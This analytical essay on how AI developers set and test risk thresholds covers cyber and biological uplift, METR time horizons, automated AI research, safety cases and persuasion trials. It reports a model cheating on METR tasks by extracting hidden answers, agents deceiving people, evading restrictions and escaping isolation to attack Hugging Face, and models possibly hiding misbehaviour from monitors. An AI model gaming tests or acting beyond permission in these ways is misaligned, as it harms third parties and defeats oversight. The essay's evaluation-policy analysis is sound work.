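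Anthropic's other plans still gave biology special priority. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that this goal concerned chemical and biological weapons, and that in October the company judged its success by comparing its work with outsiders' attempts to get past its biological classifiers.

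### Why the more testable risk came later

One explanation is that models used to be bad at hacking. AISI wrote in April 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Companies could measure the risk, and the measurements gave them little reason to act. This explains when companies acted on cyber risk, but not why biology, by contrast, kept its priority after the trials of January 2024 found little or no benefit from chatbots.

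OpenAI also set the two thresholds differently. It rates a model High in biology if the model gives a novice meaningful help, but High in cybersecurity only if the model can automate much of the work. A model can presumably help an inexperienced hacker long before it can run an attack by itself. If OpenAI had used the biological wording for both risks, models might well have reached High in cybersecurity sooner.

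The bar is probably lower in biology because the harm could be more severe. Cyberattacks happen all the time, and defenders can learn from them, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the break-in of July 2026. An engineered epidemic could do irreversible damage the first time, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence.

Security teams look for the same flaws as attackers, so a safeguard that blocks attackers will also hinder defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. The company's open-source scans found another 5,500 by October.

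Those totals show that defenders benefit, but not whether they benefit more than attackers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the totals come from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Someone also still has to fix each flaw after it is found. In November, Anthropic decided that from January 2027 it will give software makers 30 days, rather than 90, to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company made the change because it believes another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

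A high score on a hacking test is good evidence that a model can hack, but not that it would cause net harm. Biology has the same problem in principle, since virologists also use these models, but blocking a narrow range of questions about weapons hinders their work less than similar limits would hinder security work.

### Attempts, success and damage

The four researchers who wrote *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* wanted minimum thresholds that every company could share and outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack, the harm expected in a year is

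E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage when it does. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed:

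5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

They do this for ten kinds of attack and get a total of $67.9 billion in extra harm a year if anyone can use the model. The baseline is an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing the attack on AISI's network in six of ten attempts. That is a generous estimate of its success against real companies, which usually have some defences. When the researchers multiplied estimated probabilities for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They acknowledge the discrepancy but do not resolve it.

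Almost all the other inputs are the researchers' own estimates. They chose baselines for the ten kinds of attack that would add up to $500 billion, and they describe their assumptions about AI as illustrative. They also compare the annual total with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, although that figure applies to a single incident and most of their total comes from many small crimes.

The total turns out to depend surprisingly little on the test.

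| Full completions on AISI's network | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

The calculated harm from a model that never completes the network is still nearly fifty times the $1 billion reference, because $49.65 billion of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other crimes that need less skill. The researchers did not use the network to estimate how much AI helps with those crimes, so the harm calculation does not justify setting a threshold at the first full completion.

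The researchers accept this, but justify their proposed minimum, or floor, on the grounds that no model released before 2026 had completed the network, so the first completion would be a real change in capability. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate, measured using 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance, was distinguishable from zero.

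The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the type of interval chosen, a single success is enough, since one completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger it 40% of the time with ten attempts and 79% of the time with thirty.

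The calculation is more useful for thinking about safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public model would give them. The researchers suppose that restricting a model to trusted users could achieve this, but they had no data on how often criminals would pass the checks.

Companies can measure how much safeguards reduce a model's performance on cyber operations. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 50 attempts at multi-stage operations under each of several sets of safeguards. The public safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the safeguards for verified defenders, and 34 succeeded under those for approved teams that simulate attacks, about the same rate as with no safeguards. The results don't show how easily a criminal could get verified.

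The researchers also did not count any benefit to defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from low-skill crime, their total would fall to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion, still far above $1 billion.

### Why biology gets no floor

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but the researchers did not have the data to fill in its values. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Analysts can correct rough estimates for cyberattacks using breach reports and insurance claims. Experts can also refine their estimates for biology, but they have almost no attacks to check them against.

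Biology also has no counterpart to AISI's network. The researchers looked for a test that models had not saturated, that more than one organisation had validated, and that covered a whole attack. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of an attack. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering all of it, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These changes could be noise, since there are no error margins.

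Most biological tests measure knowledge, but the researchers think the main obstacles are materials and hands-on skill. They argue that gains in knowledge alone would leave the overall chance of success unchanged, so they would set a floor only on gains at the stages where those obstacles lie. Nobody has yet produced the estimates this would need.

Their own formula contradicts this. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting the planning right from 20% to 80%, and the chance of everything else going right stays at one in a thousand. The overall chance rises from 0.02% to 0.08%, which is still tiny but quadruples the expected harm. Better information would make no difference only if attackers already had all they needed, or if some other step were impossible for them.

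The researchers are nonetheless right that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. This weakens the explanation that companies put biology first because its risks were easier to measure. Three years after they did so, an attempt to derive common thresholds from measurements produced a provisional one for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons. In biology, companies had exam scores and trial results that were easy to report, and they considered the potential harm too serious to wait for better evidence.

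### How quickly the tests wear out

Cyber tests have become outdated at least as fast as biological ones. AISI measures progress by the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

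By then AISI could barely measure the two models' abilities. Only six tasks in this set take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on the simulated network, partly because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length of task they can complete. The Decoder said the two models had saturated AISI's test environment.

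Public tests have fared no better. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered such tests "useless", according to The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the scores are broadly consistent with his view. Models reach about 93% on Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag tasks. On CyberGym, which is based on real software flaws, the best score on the full set is about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software.

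The proposed floor also can't distinguish between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, or any more capable successors, because both models had passed it before the researchers published it in July 2026. The researchers suggest adding higher levels, up to attacks on well-defended targets. Those attacks would need a different test, because AISI's network is undefended.

AISI is building simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Testers can keep adding such defenses to make a network harder to attack, and run each new model on it before release. In biology, the next step up from a written exam is a laboratory trial, which takes too long to repeat for every release.

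## Tests for loss of control and automated AI research

AISI's practice networks show whether a model can carry out an attack when a tester asks it to. Researchers have no comparable test for loss of control, which concerns what AI systems might do without being asked.

Loss of control is hard to test for, partly because no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe by escaping its operators' control, so researchers can't study a past case to work out which abilities it required. Deliberate epidemics are almost as rare, but natural pandemics at least show what the harm would look like. Testers also need to measure more than abilities, because the danger depends on whether the model would use them against its operators' wishes. When a terrorist uses a chatbot, the terrorist supplies the intention, and testers need to measure only how much the chatbot helps. A model may also behave differently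 when it recognises a test, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it appears.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, is a related fear. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it could bring other dangers sooner and make new models harder to understand. The researchers judged it infeasible to estimate the harm as they had for cyberattacks, because automated AI research has no precedent. Testers therefore look for signs that should appear earlier, such as models finishing longer tasks or AI research progressing faster.

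### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. METR then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from how long the model itself can keep running.

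A short horizon can help rule out danger, because a model that usually fails at a day's work is unlikely to run a research programme by itself. METR applied this reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350). METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, both for automating AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control.

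By June 2026 the method no longer gave a usable estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

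| METR's treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The resulting range extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

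None of these methods is clearly right. There is a good reason to count the attempt as a failure, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But finding hidden test material takes skill, and that skill and the tendency to use it may matter more than the task itself for judging loss of control.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion was reasonable, but the test designed to support it contributed very little.

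OpenAI noticed incidents in which Sol tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, and told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it thought the company would probably also notice something worse. But it said a future model with far fewer such incidents might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A company that set a threshold for the number of incidents would therefore not know whether a model with a low count was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

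### Whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for automated research that a company can reach in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

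In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' improvement, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows that the two companies' rules can require the same extra progress. A year at double speed brings two years of ordinary progress, and three months at five times the speed bring 15 months, so each adds a year. The paper proposes the fivefold rate over at least three months as a minimum threshold for every company, and tries it on Claude Mythos Preview.

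Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores from many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. The increase is equivalent to about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points. To reach five times the trend, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175. This 2.7-fold rise exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic would also have to consider whether the pace would last and whether AI had caused it.

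An index also shows an acceleration late, because a model can help with research only after the work that produced it is finished. Anthropic surveys its staff to find out sooner and to learn how much AI contributes. METR explains that in February 2026 Anthropic based its finding of very low risk primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers.

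METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think the evidence adequately supported it. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

By autumn the staff's estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then.

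Both figures could be roughly right. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that faster coding helps only until the rest of the work becomes the bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half 12 times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of a week. Output then rises by a factor of about 1.85. Even instant coding could only double output. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR had warned in May.

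The estimated acceleration of 1.9 times comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But the 95% range runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the pace of progress has doubled.

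thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that including the newest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The post suggests that, on a naive extrapolation, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, could be less than a year away. METR's evidence is less definite because people still direct the research at Anthropic, but METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

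### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by the threshold factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of Anthropic's document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurement, so deciding whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold still required judgement.

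*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers the expected pace of research as well as the ability of any one model.

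Using forecasts makes sense if the measurements arrive late. An earlier version of the prospectus had already admitted that Anthropic had recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But readers cannot check the forecasts, and Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. As with nuclear weapons, people with special access can make a measurement, but the public sees little more than their conclusions.

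Meeting the threshold has less definite consequences than meeting Anthropic's biological threshold did in 2025, when specified protections were required. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to search for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. According to Zinner, the company is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

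*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses thresholds as deadlines. After a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues proposed treating most of a company's research as automated once losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and be able to detect agents misusing its computers. If Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are even roughly right, Anthropic has probably passed this threshold. Clymer and colleagues wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that waited for the threshold would start too late.

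### Arguments in place of scores

When no test score settles whether an AI system is safe, a company can make a written argument that it is, called a safety case. For example, a company that wants AI agents to write most of its code might argue that the agents lack the ability to seriously sabotage its research, and that its monitoring would catch them if they tried. It would support the first claim with capability tests and the second with staged attacks. Because each claim has its own evidence, a critic can identify which one fails.

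Anthropic has written several risk reports of this kind. In 2025 it argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents by attacking it, in an exercise from March 2026 listed in its *Featured Research*.

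These reviews involve real scrutiny, as METR showed when it rejected the argument based on 16 employees. But a safety case has no score, so two reviewers can disagree about whether it succeeds. Even if a law required companies to write safety cases, legislators would still have to decide who judges them and what happens if the judge is unconvinced.

Safety cases also depend heavily on tests, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot justify that reliance. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may succeed later with better tools or more training. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

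Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle solve this problem for misuse by being better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. For loss of control, testers would have to be better at this than the model itself. Testers can also give a model an apparent opportunity to do harm unobserved. If the model takes it, they learn something about its dispositions, but if it doesn't, they cannot conclude that it would behave well elsewhere.

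Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests will give enough warning. Companies look for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but both could appear at once. A test after training might come too late, because a company could lose control of a model while training it or using it internally.

They are right that tests cannot prove a model safe, but companies can often make a reasonable decision without proof. If a model falls far short of what a catastrophe would require, testers can considerably underestimate its ability and still be right that the danger is low. METR concentrates on capability for a similar reason. It thinks the catastrophic risk from current models is limited more by their capability than by their alignment. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even the top of the range was under six hours, which left a wide margin.

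This reply gets weaker as models improve. METR could not put a useful upper limit on Sol's horizon, and it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities grow. Once a model might be able to cause a catastrophe, the argument that it is safe has to depend more on its dispositions, where Barnett and Thiergart's objections are hardest to answer.

### The Hugging Face incident

Policymakers named loss of control as a risk before there was a good test for it. It appears in California's law and the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI tracked model autonomy from 2023 before moving most of it to its research categories. The commitments were often vague, which fits the weaker version of the measurability explanation. Some of the most burdensome responses came only after an incident in July 2026.

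AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The platform disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

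METR had described similar behaviour on a small scale in June, when Sol uncovered hidden test material. Transformer and eWeek covered that finding mainly as a measurement problem. The July attack reached a real company and weakened METR's reassurance about OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour, since OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

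The incidents also affected Anthropic's risk assessments. In June, Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". In September, it wrote in the system card for the model's successor that its assessment was more uncertain because of the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber tests.

Tests had not settled whether a model's behaviour would carry over to the real world. In July, agents showed both the ability to break into a real company's systems and a tendency to do so without permission. It was clear, even without an agreed threshold, that OpenAI's controls had failed. Companies accepted costly delays over a risk they still could not measure well, which counts against the strongest version of the measurability explanation. But the incident provided no estimate of how often such failures would happen or how bad the next one might be. Companies cannot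 rely on incidents to learn about a risk whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

Politicians and industry leaders were more divided. On 12 September Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. It presents his call as a response to the hacking incidents, but according to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

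The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

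## Persuasion and other harms to society

Researchers can test some harms to society before a company releases a model, although people often describe these harms as too vague to test. For persuasion, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to the model and measure whether they change their minds. Discrimination and job loss depend on what employers and other organisations do with a model, so they appear mainly after release, in data on large populations.

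### Trials of political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards.

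A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by almost 12 points in conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Training compute is a poor guide to persuasive ability, and large models were not always the most persuasive. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training compute would add only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. They also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the score of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching an older GPT-4o.

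The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These experiments did not compare models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments that did, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

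The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy questions themselves. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% range) |
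|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. By the same comparison, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching.

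AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

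The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 from the three opinion experiments rated their views again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

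### Comparison with biological trials

The 2025 persuasion experiments had about 500 times as many participants as Active Site's laboratory trial, which had 153, largely because they cost less per participant. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid in 2026, a participant would earn about £3 for a typical 14-minute conversation, whereas Active Site's novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

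The persuasion results are more precise than Active Site's. The 95% range for AI's lead over elite debaters is 3 percentage points wide, while Active Site's range for the difference in success rates was almost 17 points wide.

Persuasion trials also have better construct validity in one respect, since they can measure changes in real people's opinions about real policies without using a harmless stand-in. They are less realistic in other ways. Participants were paid for their attention and did not know the persuaders. Everyone communicated by text, so the canvassers could not rely on their voice or manner.

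If companies put biological risk first because they could measure it, persuasion should have become at least as prominent once trials of this quality existed. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework three months before the 2025 results appeared, so those results cannot explain the decision. But OpenAI did not restore persuasion to the framework afterwards.

### Why the results gave no agreed threshold

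A company could easily write a rule that requires safeguards for any model that moves opinions by more than 15 points, but nobody has shown that 15 points is dangerous and 10 is safe. Most biological thresholds are no more exact, but almost everyone agrees on the outcome they are meant to prevent. People disagree about whether a large change of opinion is bad. Researchers have found that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them.

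The donation experiment has the same difficulty. Claude persuaded people to give money to a children's charity, which the canvassers were also trying to do. A rule based on the size of the effect would not distinguish a fraudster from a good fundraiser.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tries to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It also distinguishes the harm done by the attempt itself from the harm that follows if the person believes or does something against their own interests.

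Researchers tested a Gemini model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with questions about public policy, investments and food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people. For a third group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

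In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one such technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two did not differ significantly. A trial that measured only changes of opinion would therefore have missed the difference in how the model behaved. Counting manipulative replies would not have been enough either, because the techniques were not consistently linked to success.

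The results also varied with the subject and the country. Explicit instructions to manipulate affected some of the financial and health outcomes. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single score for "manipulation" would hide these differences, and a company would have to decide which country and subject its threshold applied to.

A company would also have to connect changes in opinion to harm. Suppose a campaign in a country with 10 million voters holds AI conversations with 100,000 of them, and each conversation raises the chance of a vote for its side by 2 percentage points. The campaign gains 2,000 votes. It would gain 12,000 if the model were six times as persuasive, and 100,000 if the original model reached 5 million voters. These figures are invented, and a point on an opinion scale is not the same as a point of voting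 probability, but they show why the number of voters a model reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that how often people encounter a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, and that few people outside a paid study will discuss policy with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, but the researchers have not tested this. They also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, or could give more influence to the companies that decide which views their models promote. The trials do not show which outcome is more likely.

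Karnofsky's proposed tripwire, a dramatic increase in persuasive effect per dollar, addresses part of the problem because it accounts for how cheaply a campaign can reach people. Someone must still decide how large an increase is too large and whether to count campaigns that most people would approve of.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) set a threshold for harmful manipulation without settling these questions. It added the risk to its safety framework as a Critical Capability Level, its term for an ability that could create a severe risk without further safeguards. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

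Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Neither this threshold nor the company's threshold for CBRN weapons contains a number. Both depend on whether the model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company recommends the same level of protection against theft of the model's weights for both risks, but for different reasons. It expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

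Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the threshold in a trial with 610 people. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them, while the others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company said the results did not come near its alert thresholds, the levels at which it would investigate whether a model was close to the critical threshold.

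Comparing a model with the previous one can miss a gradual increase, as Anthropic admitted about its own biological testing. Comparing it with cards avoids this, but the resulting odds ratio still has to be converted into an estimate of harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the later and larger study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

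Google DeepMind treated biology more cautiously in the same report. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons under the company's updated method, but Google DeepMind kept its safeguards as a precaution. For manipulation, it promised more monitoring, better tests and a search for further safeguards. Both results were below the alert level, so something else must explain the difference in treatment, such as the severity of the harm or an earlier model having reached the biological alert level.

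Other developers test for manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess it. A company can therefore set a test and a threshold for persuasion.

### Discrimination

Many tests for bias exist. In a common design, researchers write a template such as a job reference, change only the person's sex or ethnic group, and compare the model's answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and classed 170 as covering known, predefined risks, giving bias as one example.

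The review found that these tests are much less informative about how much harm a model does. Four in five relied mainly on the share of answers that passed or failed, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less serious harms. Halving a model's biased answers does not necessarily halve the discrimination it causes, because the harm also depends on whether an employer uses the model to choose staff or just to tidy up job advertisements. The developer may not know this before release.

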